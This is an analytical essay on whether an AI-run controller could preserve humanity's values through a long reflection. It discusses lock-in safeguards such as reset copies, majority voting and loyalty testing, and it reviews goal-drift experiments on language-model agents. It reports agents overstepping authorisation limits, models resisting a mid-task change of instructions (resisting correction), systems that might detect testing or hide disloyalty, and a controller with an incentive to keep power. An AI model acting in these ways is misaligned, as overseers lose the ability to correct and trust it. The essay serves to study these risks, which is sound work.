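Dai and Ord's exchange in 2026 was partly about this danger. Dai thinks humanity could protect itself against every other risk and still have no way, early on, to ensure that its reflection stays on track. People might settle into a view that a competent process of reflection would reject, or stop reflecting too soon because they are overconfident. He therefore thinks humanity will be secure only once it has largely corrected its flaws, whereas Ord's book puts security before reflection.

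Dai explains his pessimism by listing human flaws that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or higher intelligence. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and don't realise how bad they are. He also thinks that in most places, human morality is in practice a status game that discourages careful thought. In his view, people are easy to manipulate through flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments (his examples are Objectivism and dialectical materialism), and they can also mislead themselves.

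Some readers disputed parts of Dai's list of flaws. One thought that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which Dai uses as evidence of overconfidence, looked more like fraud and bad incentives. The reader also suggested that societies may have good reasons to give philosophy low status, because a culture that honoured theorising above everything else would get little done. These replies weaken particular examples, but people can fall into a trap without having every flaw Dai lists.

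Ord accepts that Dai could well be right about traps. He still thinks humanity should deal with its urgent dangers and build good defences before it starts to reflect, but he considers it a simplification to say that all traps must be removed first. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. He is optimistic because people have made progress over three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances and with few people free to think about such questions.

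If people can detect a bias only from how the doctrine moves over time, a weaker bias does more damage before they notice it. In the example above, a statistician with perfect yearly measurements of the doctrine would need about 1,600 years to distinguish a bias of 0.001 units per year from the random movement (by two standard errors). By then, the bias would have moved the doctrine 1.6 units. Halving the bias would increase the detection time to about 6,400 years and the resulting shift to 3.2 units.

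Ord could reply that people don't have to wait for a statistical trend, because they can see what is causing the change. Someone who notices that critics of the philosophical school keep losing their jobs can warn others within a few years. This is a good reply for traps that leave people's judgement intact, but it doesn't work if the trap also leads people to believe that the critics deserved to lose their jobs.

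Ord's historical evidence is also ambiguous. Even if values had changed at random, each generation would find its recent ancestors slightly wrong and its distant ancestors very wrong, because older values had more time to move away from its own. The past would therefore look like steady progress towards the present. A commenter on *Whither Moral Progress?*, an online discussion of this problem, says that if democracy is moral, the first democrats found the right path by accident and were lucky enough to recognise it. Newton's change of mind is better evidence for Ord, because the abolitionists' case convinced a man who had once accepted the slave trade, and not just their descendants.

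The world also had many centres of power during those three thousand years. If one society went wrong, others could notice, and could survive its mistakes. Dai mainly hopes to preserve the conditions in which humanity has made progress, and to give nobody the power to derail that progress permanently. A controller has this power by definition, so custody would violate one of Dai's conditions from the start.

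### When the order of ideas decides the result

People could avoid every obvious trap and still arrive at different answers depending on what they learned first, because what they learn early shapes how they interpret what comes later. Carlsmith points out that the order may affect where someone ends up even if they eventually read every book and have every relevant experience.

*The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an essay on moral reflection, describes one way ideological drift could happen. A person's attachment to a principle might grow each time they bring their beliefs into balance, so a principle they meet early has more chances to become fixed. Some people also devote themselves to a cause out of desperation at the state of the world, and fewer might do so in a peaceful reflection with no emergencies. A controller would therefore influence the result just by keeping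 the peace.

A model called Pólya's urn shows how misleading the outcome could be. An urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, so early draws change the odds of all later ones. The share of white balls eventually settles down in every run, but any final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Two separate runs have a 64% chance of ending more than 20 percentage points apart.

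An observer inside one run would see large changes at first, then smaller ones, and finally almost none. A controller that saw opinion settle might conclude that the reflection had reached the right answer and begin the hand-over, although another run could have settled somewhere quite different. Comparing separate communities would reveal this path dependence. But agreement between them wouldn't prove that they were right, because they might all fall for the same seductive mistake. Carlsmith raises this possibility for his own idealised selves.

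Path dependence is not always a failure. In the essay on moral uncertainty, a person whose values differ between runs has "under-defined" values, meaning that all the facts about the person don't settle what they value. Carlsmith expects the many possible versions of a person to agree at least to a limited extent. For example, he expects few of them to want to eat as many bricks as they can. He suggests that nearly all of them may deserve deference despite their differences. A reader of Dai's post similarly argued that good reflection by a society should probably reject slavery and avoid cults, but that its exact degree of libertarianism may not matter. The controller therefore doesn't need every path to lead to the same values, but it needs to know which differences are harmless.

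### Detecting drift from inside

A society can't find out whether it has drifted by asking itself whether it is happy with its values, because a useful test has to be one that a drifted society could fail. Carlsmith argues that "self-ratification is too cheap", since somebody who brainwashed you into wanting nothing but paperclips could probably also make you see the process as enlightenment.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) suggest a more demanding test for AI systems and institutions that must represent human values. These systems and institutions could require a new value to be a "stepwise, demonstrable improvement" over an existing one. The new value might correct an error or omission in the old one, or resolve a conflict between two values. For example, respect for the person one is talking to could explain when honesty should come before tact. A new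 norm might qualify by helping a group reliably reach better outcomes.

They use abolition to show why the reasons matter. A ranking of preferences records only that people once accepted slavery and later rejected it, so the change looks arbitrary. A record that included the general principles behind the new view could show why it was an improvement. For example, an abolitionist could have told slaveholders that they already believed in human dignity but did not apply that belief to everyone.

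The cult could try to pass the same test. Its members might say that the founders' commitment to free debate overlooked the harm that bad arguments do to young people, and that the oath corrects this. Edelman and colleagues want to judge improvement from the perspective of the person who holds the value, or of the moral community, to avoid imposing anyone's doctrine. But if the community has already drifted a little, its members will find the next step easier to accept.

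Repeated testing also makes a mistaken idea more likely to be adopted. Suppose its supporters have it tested every ten years, and the test correctly rejects it 95% of the time. Over 300 years, the idea has a 79% chance of passing at least once. If nobody reviews ideas after they pass, a single error makes the idea permanent. If the society kept reviewing the idea after adopting it, with a 50% chance of rejecting it at each review, it would hold the idea only about 9% of the time in the long run. Continued review works only while the reviewers still judge by the standards they would have used before adopting the idea.

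One remedy is to make supporters of a change defend it to people who hold the original values, not just to those who accepted the previous step. Supporters of the oath would then have to persuade someone who had never belonged to the cult, and they would probably fail, whereas abolitionists did persuade many people raised to accept slavery. This rule might still block good changes that take generations to understand, and after a few centuries nobody may be left who holds the original values.

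Records can partly replace those people. *Value Drifts* (2025) compares versions of AI models saved at different points in training. For each topic, it measures how much the likelihood of each possible stance changes, and how quickly. A controller could similarly compare regular surveys of its society or saved copies of its advisers. This would reveal a change that everyone had forgotten, though people would still have to judge whether it was an improvement.

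The first record also has to be sound. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated societies in which language models play people with assigned values. It compares each simulated person's values in their first two conversations with their values over the whole simulation. Only 1.9% drifted with GPT-4o on the strict measure, and 6.4% with the least stable model, Gemma-4-E4B. But repeated interactions could systematically distort the intended mix of values across the population. A comparison that starts with the first two conversations can't detect a distortion that is already present in them. A controller that took its first survey thirty years into custody would have the same problem, because it would treat any drift from those thirty years as part of the founders' values.

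## Using AI to keep the controller's values fixed

An AI system saved on the first day of custody could be a better record of the founders' values than any survey, because people could still ask it questions a thousand years later. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines whether an institution with advanced AI could keep almost any set of values stable for millions of years. It proposes several safeguards that work together, built around this idea of a saved AI system.

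### Storing the values

Founders have usually left their wishes in writing, which omits most of what they thought. The Bible, for example, records too little for anyone to work out what its writers would have said about dilemmas that new technology creates. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of a founder's brain, or an AI system that had discussed edge cases with the founders at length. The council in charge of the long reflection might ask it whether launching unmanned probes counts as settling space.

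The simplest way to protect the data is to store every bit several times, compare the copies regularly, and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on a given day, and the computer keeps five copies and corrects them daily. It loses a bit only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day. For a petabyte of data, which is 8 million billion bits, the chance of losing even one bit in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000.

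This doesn't help if the computer is destroyed, so the institution would also keep copies in distant places and replace any that it lost. If five sites each had an independent 0.1% chance of burning down on a given day, and engineers could rebuild a site within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in 1,000 years would be less than one in a billion.

Both calculations assume independent failures. If a single attacker also had a 0.01% chance each year of reaching all five sites, the chance of losing everything within 1,000 years would be about 10%. The paper acknowledges that a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could still destroy the data. Even so, storage is probably the easiest part of the problem for a controller without rivals.

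A harder problem is that an AI system's values can change even when its hardware works perfectly. The system has to learn about the world to act competently, and if its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, learning might shift them. Its goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. For example, a controller instructed to return power to "humanity" might have to decide whether that includes emulated minds. Its answer could change whom it is holding power for, even though its instructions stay the same.

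### Consulting a reset copy

For hard cases, the institution could start up a copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and ask for its judgement. This copy would have had no earlier chance to drift. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. The copy could also check whether the AI systems that enforce the founders' rules still have their original goals.

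However, whoever briefs the copy can influence its answer. If the council asks it in year 800 whether the reflection has reached a result, the copy must first learn about eight centuries of philosophy from a summary. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting many copies, presenting the evidence to them in different orders, and letting some of them advise on how to brief the others. The copies could then discuss their conclusions.

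The three authors give three reasons to suspect that a better-informed copy has drifted:

- Its wishes plainly contradict values that the original stated clearly.
- A less-informed copy hears a fair summary of its wishes and is confident that they break a rule the original never wanted broken.
- Its verdict depends on the order in which it heard the arguments, or on something else that it agrees should be irrelevant.

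These tests would probably catch the slide into a cult, but in the second test, a reset copy of a founder who accepted slavery might also reject abolition.

### Voting among copies

An institution could reduce random errors by asking many copies with slightly different backgrounds to judge independently, then following the majority. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of judging a question wrongly. With three copies, the majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

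3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Adding more copies soon makes a wrong verdict very unlikely. Suppose the copies also share a flaw that makes them all wrong on 2% of questions, while their errors on the other 98% remain independent.

| Copies voting | Wrong verdicts, independent errors | Wrong verdicts, shared flaw on 2% of questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 2.8% |
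| 11 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 2% |

If all the copies share a flaw that makes them wrong in the same 2% of cases, adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 2%. If 21 copies vote on 100 hard cases during custody, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is about 0.01% with independent errors, but 87% with the shared flaw. The copies would also be unanimous in the errors the flaw causes, which could make those verdicts look especially trustworthy.

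Voting can even make errors more likely. If a question is so misleading that each copy has a 60% chance of getting it wrong, a majority of 21 copies will get it wrong 83% of the time.

Current AI systems tend to repeat their mistakes. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on AI agents that used software tools under limits on what they could do. Each model attempted each task four times. Among tasks where an agent overstepped its limits at least once, it did so in about 83–86% of attempts on average. If the errors had been independent and had occurred in 10% of all attempts, that figure would have been 29%. Some repetition is unsurprising when the same model attempts the same task several times, but a vote among copies of a model works in much the same way.

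If an AI system had a secret loyalty, every copy of it would have the same loyalty. A controller could reduce this danger by using systems from separate developers, though these might still share mistakes if they were trained on the same human writing.

### Retesting systems that have run for a long time

A controller can't do everything with fresh copies, because jobs such as scientific research require experience. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes supervising the experienced systems with copies that have spent much less time on the topic. These copies would have to approve each new design or insight. The institution would also keep testing the experienced systems in simulations, especially of crises where disloyalty could do the most harm. It would frequently reset systems whose jobs didn't require a long memory.

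Some situations would be too long or expensive to simulate. A disloyal system could also wait for a signal that testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. The three authors suggest supervising a system whenever it encounters something it knows is unprecedented, and developing tools to read its internal computations. Such tools might show that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested.

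The testers could drift too, if they saw the same material as the system they were testing. Under the proposed safeguard, a few unaffected testers could raise the alarm, and the institution could then reset everyone. This works only if some testers remain unaffected, so a flaw common to all of them would defeat it.

### How confident the authors are

The three authors consider their arguments about preserving information and defending a dominant institution solid, but they are less certain about aligning AI systems and preventing drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but admit that they can't "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". If they are right that an institution could practically eliminate the drift it wanted to prevent, the yearly risk from drift could fall far below anything in the historical record, as lock-in escape velocity requires.

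They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They think that if it gave up economic growth and technological progress, it could also avoid changes in values quite easily. This offers little reassurance about custody, because the society a controller would have to protect would be unlike this stagnant one.

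### When a whole civilisation shares a flaw

In an online discussion of the scheme, a reader raised a more general form of the shared-flaw problem by imagining a civilisation that had locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. An AI system then finds an apparently convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument relies on a reasoning flaw widespread in the civilisation, and the new arrangement actually produces something else.

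Error correction would find nothing wrong, because the stored values haven't changed. Reset copies might also accept the argument if they had the same flaw. The civilisation could spend all its resources on the wrong thing while believing it was faithful to its values.

*AGI and Lock-in* describes an extreme remedy in which the institution prevents any reasoning that could plausibly cause drift, which would halt progress in philosophy. If some argument kept causing trouble, the institution could build weak AI systems to recognise it and keep everyone else away from it. It could also halt technological progress to avoid new dilemmas.

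The reader doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch every argument that exploits a flaw. One author replied that the institution could be unreasonably conservative by giving most AI systems narrow jobs, letting a few work on technology, and allowing none to do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. The author added that this seemed like a bad idea. The reader also pointed out that technology raises philosophical questions, such as how to use an invention safely, so it may be hard to halt philosophy while continuing everything else.

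A council that banned philosophy could keep its commitment to the long reflection intact forever, but there would be no reflection left.

The same author also replied, more hopefully, that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. It might then be hard to stay wrong forever, if people had plenty of time and remained open-minded. The author was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views. Like Ord's optimism about traps, this reply assumes that drift leaves people's judgement intact.

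### Tools that block learning as well as drift

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its techniques for preventing institutional drift would work against every kind of change in values, including changes that come from reflection. In one proposal, for example, a supervisor could monitor selected parts of another system's thinking and detect a change in its goals without seeing what caused it. This protects the supervisor from a corrupting argument, but it also leaves the supervisor unable to tell whether the change is drift or moral learning.

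A controller therefore has to decide how many improvements it is willing to lose in order to prevent drift. Suppose people propose 100 changes to the society's principles during custody, of which 20 are moral learning and 80 are drift. A strict test that blocks 95% of the drift and 70% of the learning would let through four bad changes and six good ones. A looser test that blocks 80% of the drift and 20% of the learning would let through 16 of each. The looser test is better if the society can later undo its mistakes, but not if one bad change could be permanent. A controller that wanted to stay in power would therefore have a reason to claim that every mistake could be permanent.

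Preventing drift between generations could have a similar drawback. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's view that science advances when older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them. If moral progress works the same way, it may depend on new people, or new AI systems, who form their own views. A controller that designed every new system to share its values would solve the problem of succession, but it might also remove one of the main sources of moral learning.

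People could also lock in their own values. MacAskill imagines future technology that lets people choose their beliefs and preferences. In his example, a religious zealot uses it to become certain that no evidence could ever count against the faith. A person could also choose a preference that they would then want to keep, such as wanting to obey a particular teacher and to go on wanting this. A council member might sincerely use such technology to become incorruptible, but then be unable to notice if the council's idea of corruption was mistaken.

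### Preserving a procedure or a doctrine

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. A controller designed this way would preserve a procedure for reaching conclusions about what is valuable, instead of a doctrine that states them. For example, instead of the doctrine that nobody should settle other stars, it could preserve a rule that nobody may settle them until every community has heard the objections and voted in favour twice, fifty years apart.

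A reset copy would find it easier to defend a procedure than a doctrine. It could check whether critics had been free to speak and whether officials had counted the votes honestly, without having to decide whether it agreed with the conclusions of year 800, which it might reject simply because they were unfamiliar. Those checks would require much less knowledge of philosophy, so whoever briefed the copy would have fewer chances to manipulate it.

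The US Constitution shows both the appeal of this approach and its limits. MacAskill thinks its framers may have given some liberal values lasting influence, since those values have persisted in modified but recognisable form for over 250 years. They also included an amendment procedure, which later Americans used to abolish slavery in 1865. But the original text barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people, so it also protected part of a doctrine. The procedure didn't end slavery by itself, because the amendment came only after a civil war.

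Procedures also contain values, because somebody has to decide who can vote. Enslaved people couldn't, for example. The founders of a long reflection would face the same question about animals, AI systems and people who don't yet exist. A mistake in their answer could do as much damage as a mistaken doctrine if nobody could change it, but letting people change it could allow the procedure itself to drift.

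A controller could also follow every rule while defeating the rules' purpose. Under a rule of one vote per person, someone who could copy digital minds might create ten billion voters with the same opinions. A ruler who had designed the population to agree with the regime would win every vote without fraud. To prevent this, the AI system guarding the procedure would have to understand what voting is for, which would again make the outcome depend on the AI's own values.

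How much this matters depends on whether careful thinkers tend to agree in the end. *AGI and Lock-in* allows that institutions with very different starting values might converge if they were ambitious about philosophy, perhaps because there is a moral truth to discover. A roughly adequate procedure might then be enough. But if the result depends heavily on who takes part or the order in which ideas come up, small details of the procedure could determine how good the future is.

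For a controller that wants the reflection to succeed, preserving a procedure still seems clearly better than preserving a doctrine, because a procedure at least leaves room to correct the founders' conclusions if they were wrong. But the AI system must then resist most pressure to change while responding to the right kind of pressure.

### Drift in current AI systems

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can do this over much shorter periods. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models from 2024 manage a simulated share portfolio. Each model's goal was either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and it received news and emails that pushed it towards the other goal. The researchers scored goal drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each model's investments with those it made without such pressure.

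When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More emphatic instructions reduced drift considerably. The most persuasive messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by arguing that a change of strategy would help pension funds.

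A second experiment is closer to custody, in which a controller must hold power for a time and then give it up. The researchers told the models to pursue profit temporarily, then return to their main goal of cutting emissions once the fund had reached a target. All the models drifted more after a longer temporary phase, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet adhered almost perfectly to its main goal even after more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models failed to sell their old shares more often than they bought the wrong new ones. A controller with the same tendency might stop seeking new powers but keep those it already had.

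To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues filled the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. This produced much less drift, so length alone was probably not responsible. Drift increased when the models saw many examples of themselves giving nonsensical replies, which suggests that they were imitating their own past behaviour. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant. If it is right, holding power for centuries could itself make a similar system more likely to keep holding it.

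*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the share-trading test with newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, these showed no drift over 30 steps under pressure. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, many adopted its behaviour. In the hardest version, with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the correct goal but still failed to sell the old shares. The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, so it may depend heavily on the task.

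This is a problem for the reset copies, because a fresh copy that had to read its predecessor's records before taking over might pick up the drift that the reset was supposed to remove.

Menon and colleagues also changed a model's instructions halfway through a simulation, from maximising profit to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The researchers warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. For a controller, a model that ignored a legitimate order to begin the hand-over would be as dangerous as one that obeyed an illegitimate one.

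Other research suggests that drift may be biased, which is more dangerous than random drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents were much more likely to break their instructions in some value conflicts than in others. It identified the model's existing values, outside pressure and accumulated context as major potential factors. A vote among copies would not cancel a bias that comes from their shared values.

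Values in the simulated societies of *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* were also distorted in a particular direction, with many moderate characters moving towards traditional values and an emphasis on security. Some combinations of values that were rare at first became more common. If copies of a stored mind discussed a hard case before voting, they might lose the variety of opinion that made the vote useful.

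Drift can also be obvious outside simulations. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly persuaded it to lower prices and give away stock. It eventually set prices to zero, bought items including a live fish, and went broke. Perhaps no single request looked disastrous, and a controller would face persuasive people for far longer.

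A model's character can change, as well as its goals. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three openly available models while the models played 275 roles, such as reviewer, hermit and ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. The researchers used this difference to measure how far a model moved from its usual character during a conversation.

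The three models stayed close to their usual assistant character in conversations about coding and writing. All three moved much further from it in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users and in philosophical conversations about their own nature. Models that had moved away from the assistant character were more likely to answer harmful requests, though some of the other characters they took on were harmless. Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes the models as "only loosely tethered" to their usual character. A long reflection would involve a lot of philosophy and so could cause similar drift, although discussing ethics may be less disruptive than pressing a model to describe its inner life.

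This movement doesn't seem to build up automatically. The user's latest message predicted a model's position on the scale well, but predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So changing the subject might bring the model back, which is more reassuring than steady drift would be.

Lu and colleagues also found a way to hold models in place. At several layers of the model, they adjusted the internal activity, h, using the direction associated with the assistant, v, and a minimum level, τ:

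h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

The formula raises activity along the assistant direction to the minimum when it is below that level, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts designed to change the model's character, without reducing overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of those tests measured whether a model could still change its ethical views for good reasons, which a controller would most need to know before using the method.

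### Why short tests say little about centuries

These experiments covered minutes, days or weeks of activity. A system that processed 100,000 tokens a day would process 36.5 billion in 1,000 years, about 365,000 times as many as the longest runs in the original share-trading study. Frequent resets would make short tests more relevant, because no copy would run for long. But records, retrained models and the society's doctrine would carry over from one copy to the next, and drift could accumulate in them.

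The amount of testing also limits how small a risk it can rule out. If the yearly risk is h, the chance of seeing no failures in n years of testing is exp(−hn). This is 5% when h ≈ 3/n, so testers who have seen no failures can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk is below 3/n. To be as confident that it is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 years of testing without a failure.

Testers could run 30,000 copies of the AI for one year each, but copies that share a flaw wouldn't provide 30,000 independent results, and the test would cover only the first year of custody. If the risk rises with age, as it seems to have done for premodern states, the test would underestimate the risk in later years.

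Most of the experiments also measured whether models kept to goals in their instructions. A controller would more likely rely on values instilled through training, which could be more stable or could fail in different ways. The newer models' better results show that developers can fix some kinds of drift, but these results don't provide a hazard rate of drift over centuries. Testers also can't find out how a system will respond to arguments that nobody has thought of yet, and a successful long reflection would produce many of them.

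## What early lock-in would lose

A controller that didn't trust its AI systems to withstand centuries of new arguments could avoid the problem by settling the future immediately. Corruption, successor capture and ideological drift would then have much less time to change the outcome.

The case against early lock-in has four premises: present values are probably mistaken in important ways, such mistakes can make the future much less valuable than it could have been, reflection would correct some of them, and lock-in would prevent that correction. The argument needs all four, so a good objection to any one weakens it.

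### Present values are probably mistaken

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that after so many past moral errors, it would be a surprising coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) adds that these errors caused great harm. Since the agricultural revolution, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, brutal punishment and rigid ranks set by birth. These practices resulted from prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, and often even their victims did not find them obviously wrong.

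The two philosophers also consider how the present looks from rival moral positions. Opponents of abortion see more than 70 million wrongful deaths a year. Cosmopolitans see millions of children dying of easily preventable diseases, and people who care about animals see tens of billions living in misery on farms. Religious conservatives, environmentalists and socialists have their own complaints. These positions can't all be right, but nearly all imply that today's society is badly wrong about something.

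Philosophers disagree too. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 37% favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favoured deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% favoured consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Some chose more than one. If one of these theories is correct, at most 37% of those who answered favoured it. They also disagreed about whether some future AI systems will be conscious, with 39% leaning towards yes and 27% towards no.

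The philosophers agreed more about some practical questions. For example, 82% considered abortion in the first trimester permissible, and 75% considered capital punishment impermissible. A controller might therefore be able to lock in some shared conclusions without choosing a theory, although philosophers of the same period can share a mistake.

The historical argument has the same weakness as Ord's appeal to three thousand years of progress, since past values would look wrong to us even if values had changed at random. MacAskill could reply that if the changes were moral learning, earlier generations were confidently mistaken and the present one may be too, and that if the changes were random, present values are a product of chance.

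This reply assumes that there is something to be right about. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is morally better than another just because you prefer it, so you can be wrong about the facts but not about your basic values. In the survey, 62% favoured moral realism and 26% favoured moral anti-realism, which often includes subjectivism. But even a subjectivist might care about what they would prefer after more thought, and has little reason to want somebody else's preferences locked in.

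### A few mistakes can cost most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing it with gambles. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, which humanity would reach only if things went exceptionally well, counts as 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if getting it for certain is as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction.

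They then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. They argue that even this world could fall far short of the best possible one. Its citizens might create too few people, or treat digital minds as property. A society could also fill the galaxies with blissful beings that learn nothing and have no friends. That would be excellent if only experience matters, but if knowledge and friendship matter too, it would lose nearly all the value it could have had, and the inhabitants might never notice the mistake.

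Several moderate mistakes can add up to a large loss if the value of the future is a product of separate factors. Suppose the nine-member council locks in its views on its first day. It achieves 60% of what is possible in its treatment of digital minds, 80% in its choice of population size, 70% in its idea of a good life, 90% in how it divides up space, and 90% in preventing suffering. The average is 78%, but the eventual value is much lower:

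0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.27

Correcting only the treatment of digital minds, from 60% to 90%, would raise the eventual value to 41%. Raising every factor to 90% would bring it to 59%.

One very bad factor can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example with six factors, five between 0.87 and 0.99 and one at 0.03. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. In a simple model with five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future achieves about 3% of the maximum, and only about one in 1,300 achieves more than half.

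These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the factors were added instead of multiplied, the council's future would be worth 78%. Multiplication is plausible when one good is worth little without another, as with a vast population that isn't happy, but it may not hold for every pair of goods. The factors may not be independent either, since people who think carefully about digital minds would probably also think carefully about population. If the five factors were always equal, the average future in the simple model would be worth 17% instead of 3%.

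*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a forum post, points out that with hundreds of factors the average future could be worth around 10^-20 of the best. In the simple model, about 66 factors would be enough to produce that figure. Nobody knows how many moral questions to count separately, so the model shows how a large loss could happen but can't be used to estimate its size. The post also objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures worse than extinction. Including them could make the estimated loss from a locked-in mistake much larger.

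A future with only a small fraction of the best future's value could still be wonderful. A commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren, because even our own world without its harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Some people would gladly accept such a world, particularly if trying for a better one meant they might lose it.

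### Reflection would correct some mistakes

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues against the view that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. If that view were right, even a global dictator could have a good chance of creating a mostly great future. Surprisingly many readers of the essay's drafts believed this.

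People with different moral views now agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any goal. Once technology has supplied them in abundance, people would have to decide what to use them for, and their ideals could move apart. Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may diverge as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles.

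Moral realism wouldn't guarantee agreement in practice. If there are moral truths, they might seem so alien that people would not act on them, or would avoid learning them. If there are none, there may be nothing to make people with different starting points converge. Two people could both become classical utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, and still disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently. Each might then think the other's ideal future would lose almost all the value it could have had.

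Past moral progress is limited evidence that reflection will succeed. People who suffered discrimination could protest, strike and persuade others, but the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can't. Engineers could also design digital minds that never complain. A long reflection would therefore have to correct some mistakes without help from the victims.

These are strong reasons to doubt that everyone would reach the same complete moral view, but the case against early lock-in requires only that some mistakes can be corrected. According to the essay, advanced AI will probably help people find factual errors and clear-cut mistakes in reasoning, which cause some of today's moral disagreements.

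People who still disagree could also trade. Suppose one group would be satisfied with a common-sense utopia, while another wants as much total wellbeing as possible. The first group could take the Milky Way and the second could take every other galaxy within reach, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. According to the essay, partial agreement combined with trade is the most likely route to a mostly great future. Trade works less well between groups that each want all the resources for a different purpose. Someone could also threaten to create suffering to extort resources from people who care about it, and carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

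Trade also requires people with different values to have something to bargain with. A controller that locked in its own values early could prevent this bargaining. One that protected a reflection for 1,000 years would have to make sure groups it disagreed with still had some power at the end.

MacAskill's changing estimates show how uncertain this is. He once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised that to close to 10% because of the arguments in the essay, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after further analysis. These figures suggest a lot of room for improvement, but they don't show how much a long reflection would achieve.

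Forethought argues that an ordinary person who expects no convergence would still gain very little by seeking power to impose their own values. Someone with a billionth of the world's power who increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth, and could probably do more good by assuming that convergence is possible. This argument doesn't apply to a controller, which already has most of the power. A controller certain that others would never come to share its values might do best, by its own standards, by locking those values in. Its main reason to wait would be that it might change its own mind.

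### Lock-in prevents correction

Rulers have long tried to make their values permanent, with mixed success. MacAskill's Forethought essay on path-dependence quotes examples from his book. A crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. In England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass. Elizabeth could reverse the policy because Mary had died and many Protestants had survived. A controller with loyal AI systems and no need for successors could prevent both a change of ruler and the survival of dissenters.

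Space settlement could make some mistakes permanent even without a controller. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely. A bad initial division would then be very hard to correct.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show how AI could slow changes in values without anyone forbidding them. In their model, each person has an AI assistant that learns the person's values from the past. The person's values, V, move towards E, the values that best fit current social conditions. The assistant pulls them back towards M, its possibly outdated model of the person:

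dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

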